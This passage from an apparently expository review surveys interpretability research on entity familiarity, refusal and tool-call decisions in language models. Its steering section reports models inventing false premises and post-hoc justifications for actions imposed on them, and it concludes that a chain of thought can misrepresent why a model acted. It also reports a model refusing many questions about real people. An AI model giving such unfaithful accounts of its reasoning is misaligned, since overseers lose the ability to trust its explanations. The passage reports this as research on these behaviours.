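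The number of views of a name's Wikipedia page was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32. This probably understates the value of popularity, because a few names get far more views than the rest and an ordinary correlation handles such skewed data badly. When Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views with a cut-off, the probe still did better, but not always by much. For the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's short biographies, the change raised popularity's correlation from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the probe.

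A probe that has access only to a subject's name gives every question about that subject the same score. Pythia 12B, for instance, answered eight of twelve questions about George Washington correctly, and a single score cannot distinguish those eight from the other four. The probe therefore measures familiarity with a subject, even though it was trained on the correctness of the model's answers.

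### Features for known and unknown names

Instead of training a probe, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for the signal among directions that another method had already extracted from the model, without any labels for known and unknown names. That method is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large dictionary:

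activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate reconstructions and for using many directions at once, so most a values are zero for any given token. Researchers call the directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the sentiment of a sentence.

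Ferrando and colleagues collected thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested whether Google's Gemma 2 models could complete facts about them, such as the director of a film. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the names in between. They then scored every feature by

share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active,

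and did the reverse to find features for unknown names. To find general features, they picked the ones whose worst score across the four categories was highest. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men".

Next they steered the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. Adding the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Steering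 had similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

These pushes were about twice the size of the activations, so they could have disturbed much more than familiarity. The unsteered model said that a player called Leo Barnhorst came from Berlin, although it had failed every factual test about him. With a moderate push, it replied that it lacked the information. With stronger pushes, it called him a footballer and changed the spelling of his name.

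The unknown-name feature also seems to affect whether the model can recall a fact. When the model answers such questions, certain attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more strongly to known names, but adding the unknown-name feature weakened their attention even when the name was known. The model may therefore have refused some questions under steering because it could no longer retrieve the fact, rather than because it used unfamiliarity as a reason to decline.

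### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how recognising a name can lead to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model and mapped how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the reply. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

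One of their prompts asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model apologises that it can't find a sports figure of that name. Their account of how it gets there, and why the same question about Michael Jordan gets an answer, has four steps:

1. The format of a conversation with an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
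3. If the model recognises the name, as it does with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and inhibit the features from the first two steps.
4. If nothing inhibits the "can't answer" features, the reply begins with an apology.

In this circuit, refusal is on by default, and a familiar name switches it off. The default appears to come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Without the conversation format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

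Most of the interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-name features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be large compared with the features' natural activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their maps gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes, so the circuit is best read as a description of what this model does on some questions.

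The circuit can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people in his field wrote. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, it said it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, while no "known answer" features were active on the Batson question. Weakening the features active on the Karpathy question enough made the model refuse that question as well.

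The label "known answer" is therefore too strong for some of these features, which were active when the model did not have the answer. They behaved more like signals that the name was familiar. People made a similar mistake in Koriat and Levy-Sadot's experiment, where Yale's fame led them to expect that they would recognise which state it is in.

### A model that answers by default

Some models do not refuse by default. Kazei tested three small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after that data ended. The obscure questions can distinguish a model that reacts to unfamiliar subjects from one that reacts to recent dates.

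Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B got 102 of the 153 obscure questions wrong and refused none. All 147 of its refusals were on the recent questions, almost all of which mention a year. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and refuses mainly when it detects signs that a question is too recent. A search of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary supported this, as it found features for refusal but none that marked invented answers in general. But the date can't fully explain the refusals, because the model also gave wrong answers to 246 recent questions. Among the recent questions it got wrong or refused, a probe predicted the refusals 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier based on the question's text.

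Kazei's steering results also show that counting refusals by their opening words can overstate how often a model refuses. On 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly, steering its activations strongly towards refusal made every reply open with words typical of its refusals, such as "As of", but only nine of the replies refused. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, produced about the same proportion of refusals. The direction Kazei found seems to control how the reply opens, and the model may still give an answer after that.

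Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei groups it with Gemma 2 and Claude as a model that refuses by default, based on this behaviour rather than on a test of whether known names suppress the refusal. Training is the most likely cause of the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had confidently got wrong in earlier tests, and Kazei found no equivalent in the technical reports for Qwen3 or Gemma. The contrast with Gemma may be smaller than this suggests, because according to Google's report on Gemma 2, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, the model's training data included examples encouraging refusals.

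### Degrees of familiarity in twelve models

The experiments so far mostly compare known names with unknown ones. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether the signal also varies with the degree of familiarity. Brzezinka used the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten equal groups by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. The test also included 240 invented names made to look like real Polish ones. Each prompt asked, in Polish, who or what the name was, and Brzezinka recorded the activations at the last token of the question.

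For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate names in the three most popular groups from invented ones. The probe's score estimates how likely a name is to be real. If familiarity comes in degrees, this score should rise with page views among the real names. The table gives the rank correlation between score and page views, which is 1 if the names fall in the same order on both and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

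| Family | Training in Polish | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Built mainly for Polish | 1.5 to 11 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Further Polish training of existing models | 4 to 12 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | Part of a multilingual mix | 4 and 12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | Part of a multilingual mix | 1.7 to 14 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Size explains little of this variation, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored far below the smallest Bielik. Training on Polish text explains much more. Brzezinka also tested the models that two of the PLLuM models were built from, and further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. These before-and-after comparisons are stronger evidence than the comparison between families, because only four families were compared and they differ in many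 ways.

Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may still encode information about popularity despite their low correlations. Their probes separated real names from invented ones, but a probe trained for that task may give nearly every real name a high score, regardless of popularity. A probe trained directly on page views might have found more of this information. The correlation also depends on which names are tested. In an earlier pilot with 336 real names, divided into well-known and obscure, the average correlation was 0.75.

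Brzezinka also tested whether the probes were responding only to the Polish wording. Six models kept 96 to 101% of their ability to separate well-known names from invented ones when the question was in English and the name stayed the same. On names the probe had not seen in training, the Bielik models kept 98 to 100%, but the Gemma-4 models kept only 74 to 93%.

### Steering Gemma-4

Among the largest models from each of the four families, only Gemma-4-12B refused to answer. The other three gave no refusals in 1,600 answers each, even though their activations separated real names from invented ones. A model can therefore have a familiarity signal without using it to abstain. Gemma-4-12B refused 52 to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities, so its refusals did not depend on unfamiliarity alone. The difference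 suggests that its training made it especially cautious about biographies.

To test whether familiarity influences these refusals, Brzezinka used an older set of 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Brzezinka found the familiarity direction by comparing the well-known athletes with the other two groups, then steered along it at a single layer while the model processed the question and wrote its reply.

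| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Direction of the push | Refusals with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | Towards unfamiliar | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | Towards familiar | 0% |

When pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent made-up biographies. The effect grew steadily with the size of the push, and the pushes were much smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiments. By Brzezinka's formula, eliminating refusals took a push about 13% as long as the activation vector, and making the model refuse every time took one about 39% as long. Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal, but they are a weak comparison because they often reduced the output to nonsense.

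This is the strongest evidence that a direction associated with familiarity can control refusal, but it doesn't establish that the model normally decides this way. Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to compute it, and the direction also separates famous people from obscure ones and real names from invented ones. The push acted on every word of the reply, so it could have changed the model's behaviour well after the model had read the name. A better test would use new names and apply the push only while the model reads the question.

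Brzezinka found another direction, nearer the output, by comparing questions about unfamiliar athletes that the model refused with those it did not. Steering the model against this direction cut refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36% but had no effect on well-known ones. The two directions were nearly orthogonal. The model may represent whether a name is familiar in its middle layers and use this later to produce a refusal, much as in the Claude circuit, but Brzezinka did not test whether the earlier direction acts through the later one.

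### Checking before or after the answer

A familiarity signal that is available before the model answers could serve as a gate that takes little compute. Brzezinka compared three such gates with others that need the model to write at least one answer first. One of the three is the probe. Another, dispersion, measures how widely activity spreads across a layer's neurons, and the third measures how uncertain the model is about its first token. Among the gates that need an answer, semantic entropy samples five answers and measures how much their meanings disagree. MIND, EigenTrack and D²HScore examine activations from a single answer, and Brzezinka had to adapt all three.

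The measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). The gate ranks the questions from safest to riskiest. AURC is the average of the model's error rates on the safest question alone, the safest two, and so on up to the full set. Lower is better, and a random ranking would give an AURC close to the model's overall error rate.

| Gate | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
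| *Before the answer* | | | | |
| Familiarity probe | 0.701 | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.712 |
| Dispersion | 0.719 | 0.916 | 0.852 | 0.771 |
| First-token uncertainty | 0.722 | 0.985 | 0.886 | 0.745 |
| *After the answer* | | | | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.381 |
| MIND | 0.785 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.353 |
| EigenTrack | 0.712 | 0.964 | 0.909 | 0.383 |
| D²HScore | 0.728 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.405 |
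| *Overall error rate* | 0.841 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.600 |

Averaged over the four models, every gate applied after the model answers beat the probe, scoring 0.708 to 0.773 against the probe's 0.797 (lower is better). Most of that lead comes from Gemma-4-12B, where the language model that graded the answers often marked refusals as correct. Gemma refused mostly on unfamiliar names, so a gate that avoided those names lost credit for the refusals. The probe did worse on Gemma than random ranking would have. When Brzezinka excluded the refusals, no gate was much use on Gemma, which answered 90% of the remaining questions incorrectly.

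On the other three models, the probe averages 0.825, close to semantic entropy's 0.817 and better than the other three later gates, which average 0.862 to 0.895. That is a good result for a check that needs no answer, but the test favoured the probe. A quarter of the 320 names were invented, so any answer about them was wrong, and the probe had been trained to spot invented names. Users probably ask about invented people much less often. The comparison is also imprecise because the models were right about so few of the real names. Qwen3-14B, for example, was usually right about only seven of the 240.

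### Exposure, popularity or correctness

A familiarity signal could reflect how much text about a name was in the model's training data, how popular the name is, or how likely the model is to answer correctly. These are usually correlated, so they are hard to separate.

The evidence for exposure is the most direct because it comes from changing the models' training data. Further training in Polish made the signal follow the popularity of Polish names more closely, and training Llama 2 on articles about particular names raised those names' scores. Page views are only a stand-in for exposure. Brzezinka's counts covered a recent twelve-month period, after the models' training data ended, and didn't measure how often a name appeared in that data.

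The probes may succeed partly because invented names look slightly unusual. A classifier that used only the letter patterns in Brzezinka's names separated real from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.786. The probes reached 0.859 to 0.934 on the largest models, so they also detected something beyond letter patterns.

Accuracy rises with familiarity in some models but not in others. Bielik-11B's accuracy rose from 6% on the least popular names to 68% on the most popular. Qwen3-14B's activations separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.859, but the model answered correctly only 16% of the time even on the most popular names. Its training was apparently enough for it to recognise real names, but not to learn much about the people and places they refer to.

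Brzezinka reports that familiarity helped predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B even after accounting for page views and the type of name. Brzezinka also reports that a gate based on the probe beat one based on page views alone on Bielik-11B, with AURCs of 0.662 and 0.606 respectively. Lower AURC is better, so the page-view gate did better if the values are correct as printed. The probe may add some information to popularity, but this comparison doesn't show that it should replace page views.

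Models may also represent their chance of being right separately from familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that a Gemma chat model had answered rather than refused. They found a feature at the end of the prompt that distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature was active on statements about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It could respond to the whole question, whereas the known-name and unknown-name features came from the name.

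Kazei found that how well a model's activations predict whether its answers are correct varies by model. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B's activations was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier based on the question's text. For Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage was 4.4 points. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded its refusals. This doesn't prove that Llama assesses the particular question, because the gap could be large just because the probe can detect how familiar Llama is with a name and a text classifier can't.

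Some of the confusion comes from researchers defining familiarity differently. Ferrando and colleagues defined it by whether the model recalled facts, and Brzezinka by whether a name was real or well known. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) has a model write a short description of a subject without tools and then use search to check it. The familiarity score is the share of claims that the search supports. This score tracked whether models could answer a related question unaided, but we should expect some relationship because the score itself measures factual accuracy.

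### Refusing is not searching

Evidence that familiarity affects refusal is not evidence that it affects tool calls, because a model that does not recognise a name could refuse, guess or search, and its training may link unfamiliarity to any of these or to none. Refusing is also less necessary when the model can search. There appears to be no published experiment that steers a familiarity direction and measures how often the model searches.

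The closest study is *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* by Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), but they steered a direction for calling tools, derived from the prompts most and least likely to trigger a call. They also measured how calls varied with the subject's popularity in two models. Qwen3-4B's tendency to start a search was almost the same for popular and obscure subjects, while Gemma-4-E4B searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of questions about popular ones.

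Removing the tool-calling direction from Gemma-4-E4B's activations raised these rates to 99% and 97%. Chen and colleagues conclude that this direction carries the signal that separates known from unknown questions. They may be right, but two rates so close to 100% could hardly differ, whether or not the signal was removed. Even if the direction does carry it, the experiment can't show whether the signal reflects familiarity with the subject or the model's estimate of whether it can answer.

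A direct test would be to give Gemma-4-12B a search tool and steer it along Brzezinka's familiarity direction only while it reads the name. If familiarity drives the decision to search, steering towards unfamiliar on a famous athlete's name should make the model search more, and steering towards familiar on an obscure athlete's name should make it search less. If steering changes how often the model refuses but not how often it searches, the model must base its searches on something else.

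## Whether the tool decision comes before the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they reply or call a tool. This text often reads as if the model were weighing whether it needs the tool. The model may make the choice while writing the text, or it may have already chosen by the first word and use the text only to justify the choice.

To test whether a model decides to call a tool before it reasons, researchers run it on many requests and record whether each run ends in a tool call. They then train a probe to predict that action from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, so researchers also steer the model towards or away from a tool call and count how often the action changes.

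### Predicting the action before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran this test on two small open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In their main benchmark, When2Call, the model gets a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. They built a second benchmark from parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixing simple requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool fits. The probes had to predict only whether the model would call a tool.

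Before the models had written anything, the best probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. Probes trained about 5% of the way through the reasoning did much worse, but AUROC rose again to nearly 1 by the end. A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same pattern.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces, perhaps as a way of checking. But the dip could also appear without the model becoming undecided. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to begin its whole response, while a token 5% into the reasoning is often in the middle of a sentence that restates the request. The activations at that later token may mostly help predict the next few words, and the model can still use the earlier activations through attention.

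The probes taken before the reasoning and at the end of it predicted the same action in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the reasoning changed the choice or the early probe was wrong.

### Steering the choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their steering direction by comparing activations just before the reasoning in runs that ended in a tool call and runs that didn't. They tested it on 100 new requests per condition, trying to suppress calls on requests where the model had called a tool and to induce them where it hadn't. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the model's action.

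| Model | Benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Stronger pushes generally changed more actions, although suppression in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call stayed at around 10% whatever the strength.

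The direction clearly influences the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that the state before the reasoning does. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote, so the push could have worked by altering the reasoning or by acting when the model began its call. Qwen3-4B's results hint that the reasoning played some part. The same push changed more actions when the model reasoned than when it didn't, which wouldn't be expected if the reasoning only justified a choice already made. But reasoning also makes the output longer, which gives the push more tokens to act on.

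### Reasons for an imposed choice

One of the requests was "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that this tool couldn't play a song and told the user so. The probe had given a tool call a probability of 0.16. When steered towards calling, the model again noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then assumed that the user wanted the song played with it. It concluded "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made that call.

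Steering the model in the other direction, away from calling a tool, produced a different kind of reasoning. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model quickly called a search tool. The steered model went back and forth over whether the city's name needed a state after it, wrote almost three times as much, and asked the user for more details.

To see how common such reasoning was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models compare each steered response with the unsteered one and assign it to one of six categories. The judges agreed on 161 of the 215 cases in which steering had induced a call. Of those responses, 156 either contained invented facts or intentions that supported the call, or mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. The judges also agreed on 88 cases in which steering had suppressed a call. Only four of these fell into the same two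 categories, while 61 showed long hesitation or wavering between actions and 23 contained a fluent argument for not calling. Such justifications are therefore typical of induced calls but not of suppressed ones. This may be because calling an unsuitable tool needs an excuse, whereas raising a doubt can justify not calling.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar behaviour on yes-or-no questions. When they steered a model towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, it wrote the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model wrote correct premises and still gave the steered answer, so some of the steering's effect seems to have bypassed the reasoning.

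These results show that a fluent chain of thought can be a poor guide to why a model acted. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning, because the experimenters imposed the choice, and a model that justifies an imposed choice might still make its own choices by reasoning.

### Evidence that the choice forms later

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, compared activations before and at the end of the reasoning in Qwen3 models of four sizes. They studied two kinds of error, needless calls and missed calls, rather than tool calls in general. They counted a call as needless if no suitable tool was available, which differs from searching for an answer the model already knows. They counted a call as missed if the model didn't use a suitable tool that the request required.

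Errors of this kind can be rare, so Ke and colleagues report average precision as well as AUROC. To calculate average precision, the experimenter ranks the requests from most to least suspicious. At each real error, they note what share of the requests so far were errors, and they average those shares. A score of 1 means all the errors came first, and a random ranking gives a score of about the overall share of errors.

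| Qwen3 size | Needless calls, before reasoning | Needless calls, end of reasoning | Missed calls, before reasoning | Missed calls, end of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.907 | 1.00 | 0.812 | 0.991 |
| 4B | 0.083 | 0.676 | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.415 | 0.674 | 0.917 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0.933 | 1.00 |

In Qwen3-4B, the probe could hardly detect needless calls before the reasoning but did far better at the end of it. It could detect most missed calls from the start. Ke and colleagues conclude that the decision to make a needless call forms during the reasoning.

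The evidence for this is uneven. In the smallest model, needless calls were already easy to predict before the reasoning. In the 8B model, average precision rose but AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.743, so whether the later probe was better depends on the measure. Errors were also rare. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B's rate of needless calls was below 2% under each of three system prompts, so its scores are probably based on only a few cases.

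With reasoning turned off, by contrast, a probe at the end of the prompt picked out Qwen3-4B's needless calls with an AUROC of 0.994. Under a neutral system prompt, turning reasoning on cut the rate of needless calls from 29.7% to 0.7% and raised the rate of missed calls from 17.3% to 19.1%. Reasoning would probably not have this effect if it only justified the choice the model would have made without it.

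In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a clearer contrast in a related task, where an assistant following a group conversation must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They compared Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before each choice, with a version they had trained to output the choice directly.

In the direct version, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.997. In the reasoning version, a probe at the same point scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The choice was still no easier to predict three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and the score jumped to 0.976 only at the end.

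The direct version's score is unsurprising. Its choice is the next token, so the activations at that point have to contain it. The reasoning version's low early score is more informative, although it comes from three-line contexts. In full conversations, Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal beyond that in the text.

They also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the choice. Cutting the reasoning off partway changed many choices, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so the first result alone is weak evidence that the content matters. The model seems to depend partly on having some text where its reasoning would go. However, the first half of the real reasoning brought the choices closer than filler did to those the model made after reasoning in full. The effect was modest but statistically reliable.

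### Why the timing varies

Studies of ordinary questions suggest that models settle on an answer earlier when the task needs less reasoning. Cox and colleagues found that probes applied before the reasoning predicted answers about anachronisms, sport and social behaviour with an AUROC above 0.9 for most models. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Probes could predict their answers to easy recall questions early in the reasoning, while hard science questions seemed to require actual reasoning. The models backtracked or had sudden insights almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the predicted answer, so these moments were probably genuine.

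In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the moment of commitment without a probe by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence, forcing the model to answer, and recording its confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B, confidence usually rose in one jump, typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. This jump came 43 to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task, compared with 13 to 23% in a Gemma 4 model.

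The reasoning before the jump affected the answer much more than the reasoning after it. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in the text before the jump, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. A chain of thought can thus contain reasoning that affects the answer, followed by a long stretch that has little effect. However, they left out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results can't show how often a model has its answer from the start.

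Tool choices probably also vary in how much reasoning they take. Noticing that a tool list contains no music player should take little, while checking whether a request supplies everything a tool needs may take more.

### What a probe may be reading

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, argue that a probe may detect what the model is about to write instead of what it has decided. A model that considers several candidates names them in its reasoning, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe could detect that information and appear to have found the final answer.

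Han and colleagues tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took activations from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict the candidate it was about to name and another to predict its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). In an exploratory follow-up, they replaced these activations with ones from just before the model named a different candidate. This changed which candidate the model named next in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%.

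The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. Probes could read both the model's final answer and the next option it would mention, but the final answer was much easier to read. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

For tool use, this objection applies less to scores measured before the reasoning than to those measured at its end. A chain of thought usually opens by describing the request, as both versions of the Baby Shark response did, so the next few words can't easily explain a high early score. By the end, the model has often just stated what it will do. The nearly perfect late scores in several of these studies may partly reflect that text, and so overstate how much of the decision formed late. The low early scores don't have this problem, but Han and colleagues also warn that a probe can fail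 to find information that is there.

A probe might also predict the action just by detecting what kind of request the prompt contains. On When2Call, the right action depends largely on whether a suitable tool is listed and whether the request is complete. Competent models usually choose the right action, so a probe that detects these features would predict their actions well.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran into this problem when predicting which tool a request needed. A text classifier that saw only the request did about as well as the model's activations. They then shuffled the list of tools, which can change the model's pick without changing the request. Only Gemma 3 4B's activations clearly reflected the model's own choice. They matched the tool it picked under the current order 172 times and the one it picked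 under the other order 75 times. The two counts were equal in Qwen 3 4B, and they were 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Steering partly answers this objection, because pushing the model along a direction that merely recorded a feature of the prompt shouldn't change its action. But the direction might represent that a suitable tool is available. Steering would then lead the model to treat an unsuitable tool as suitable, which is roughly what happened with the volume control. A comparison with a text-only classifier, like Mendi and Bent's, would help settle this, but Esakkiraja and colleagues' main analysis doesn't include one.

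A probe applied before the reasoning can predict at most how likely a model is to call a tool. The same prompt produces the same activations each time, but models choose their words partly at random, so one run may call a tool and another may not. Any difference between runs must therefore arise after the prompt. Ke and colleagues ran each request eight times and left out those with mixed outcomes, about an eighth of the requests they had collected to train Qwen3-4B's needless-call probe. This avoids contradictory labels, but it also removes the requests where the reasoning is most likely to determine whether the model calls a tool.

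### Whether steering creates unnatural states

A strong push may put a model into a state it never reaches on its own. Esakkiraja and colleagues added up to 12 times the average difference in activations between calls and non-calls, and up to 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. A badly disturbed model might act at random, and with only two possible actions, random behaviour would often look like a changed decision. Cox and colleagues found that pushes of the same size in irrelevant directions changed up to about half of the answers in some models, as guessing would.

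Control experiments make it unlikely that steering changed the tool decisions just by disrupting the model in general. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it never changed the action. Ke and colleagues compared their steering direction with one built from randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B called a tool when none was available 53% of the time without steering, 11% with the real direction and 58% with the random one. Cox and colleagues add that a model has to reason fairly well to invent a false premise that supports the steered answer.

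None of this shows that the model normally reaches its choice in the same way, since even a coherent response can come from an unusual internal state. Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one model they tried that was trained specifically to reason.

Wu, Wang and colleagues added their direction only once, at the last token of the prompt. This switched the model to a chosen tool in 56 to 78% of the pairs they tested, depending on the model. But they had already written the start of the tool call, so the model produced the tool's name next, without reasoning first. A better test of early commitment would add the direction once and then let the model reason normally. If the action still changed, the state before the reasoning would have a lasting effect on the choice.

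### Early does not mean based on familiarity

The early probes suggest that, on requests like those in When2Call and BFCL, a model often leans strongly toward calling or not calling a tool before it writes a word, and usually acts on that leaning after it reasons. For other choices, or in other models, the final action is hard to predict until the reasoning is nearly over.

Even when a model chooses early, it may have found an answer first. By the last token of the prompt, the model has passed the whole request through all its layers, which may be enough to retrieve a fact. Cox and colleagues could often read the answer at that point. A model could therefore retrieve an answer, assess it and decide not to search before the first word of its reasoning. In Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment, the deadline was too short for people to retrieve the answer before choosing, but measuring a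 model before its first word doesn't rule out that it has already retrieved one.

The early signal could also come from something that has little to do with familiar names. "Baby Shark" is a well-known song, but the right action depended on the lack of a music player. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used activations from before the reply to predict whether six models would fail a task without a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The tasks included multiplying very large numbers and tracing computer programs as well as recalling facts, so the signal could reflect the difficulty of the task. It also tracks whether a model needs a tool, and models don't always call one when they need it.

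An early choice could therefore come from familiarity, a quick self-assessment, the available tools or a trained habit, and a probe could predict the action equally well in each case. Reder and Ritter could isolate the effect of familiarity because they varied it separately from knowledge of the answer, but the experiments on tool calls did not vary familiarity.

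## From an internal sign of need to an actual tool call

Being able to predict a tool call before a model starts reasoning doesn't show that the call is a good idea. To judge that, researchers compare whether the model needs the tool for the question, whether its activations contain a sign of that need, and whether it calls the tool. Suppose a model often gets 867 × 671 wrong but doesn't use its calculator. If nothing in its activations reflects the difficulty, developers have to improve the model's self-assessment. If its activations do contain a sign of difficulty but this has no effect on the call, developers have to get the model to act on that sign.

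### Defining need for each model

Earlier benchmarks mostly used people or a strong language model to label each question as needing a tool or not, and applied the same label to every model. That works for obvious cases, such as looking up today's weather or paraphrasing a paragraph. But one model may multiply three-digit numbers reliably while another needs a calculator, so a fixed label will be wrong for one of them. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead ran every question ten times on each model without tools, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. They counted a tool as necessary for that model if any of the ten answers was wrong.

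This test is strict and slightly noisy. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being right in all ten runs, so the question has about a 40% chance of counting as one that needs a tool. More runs make the test stricter. Averaged over four models, the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% with five runs to 34.7% with fifteen.

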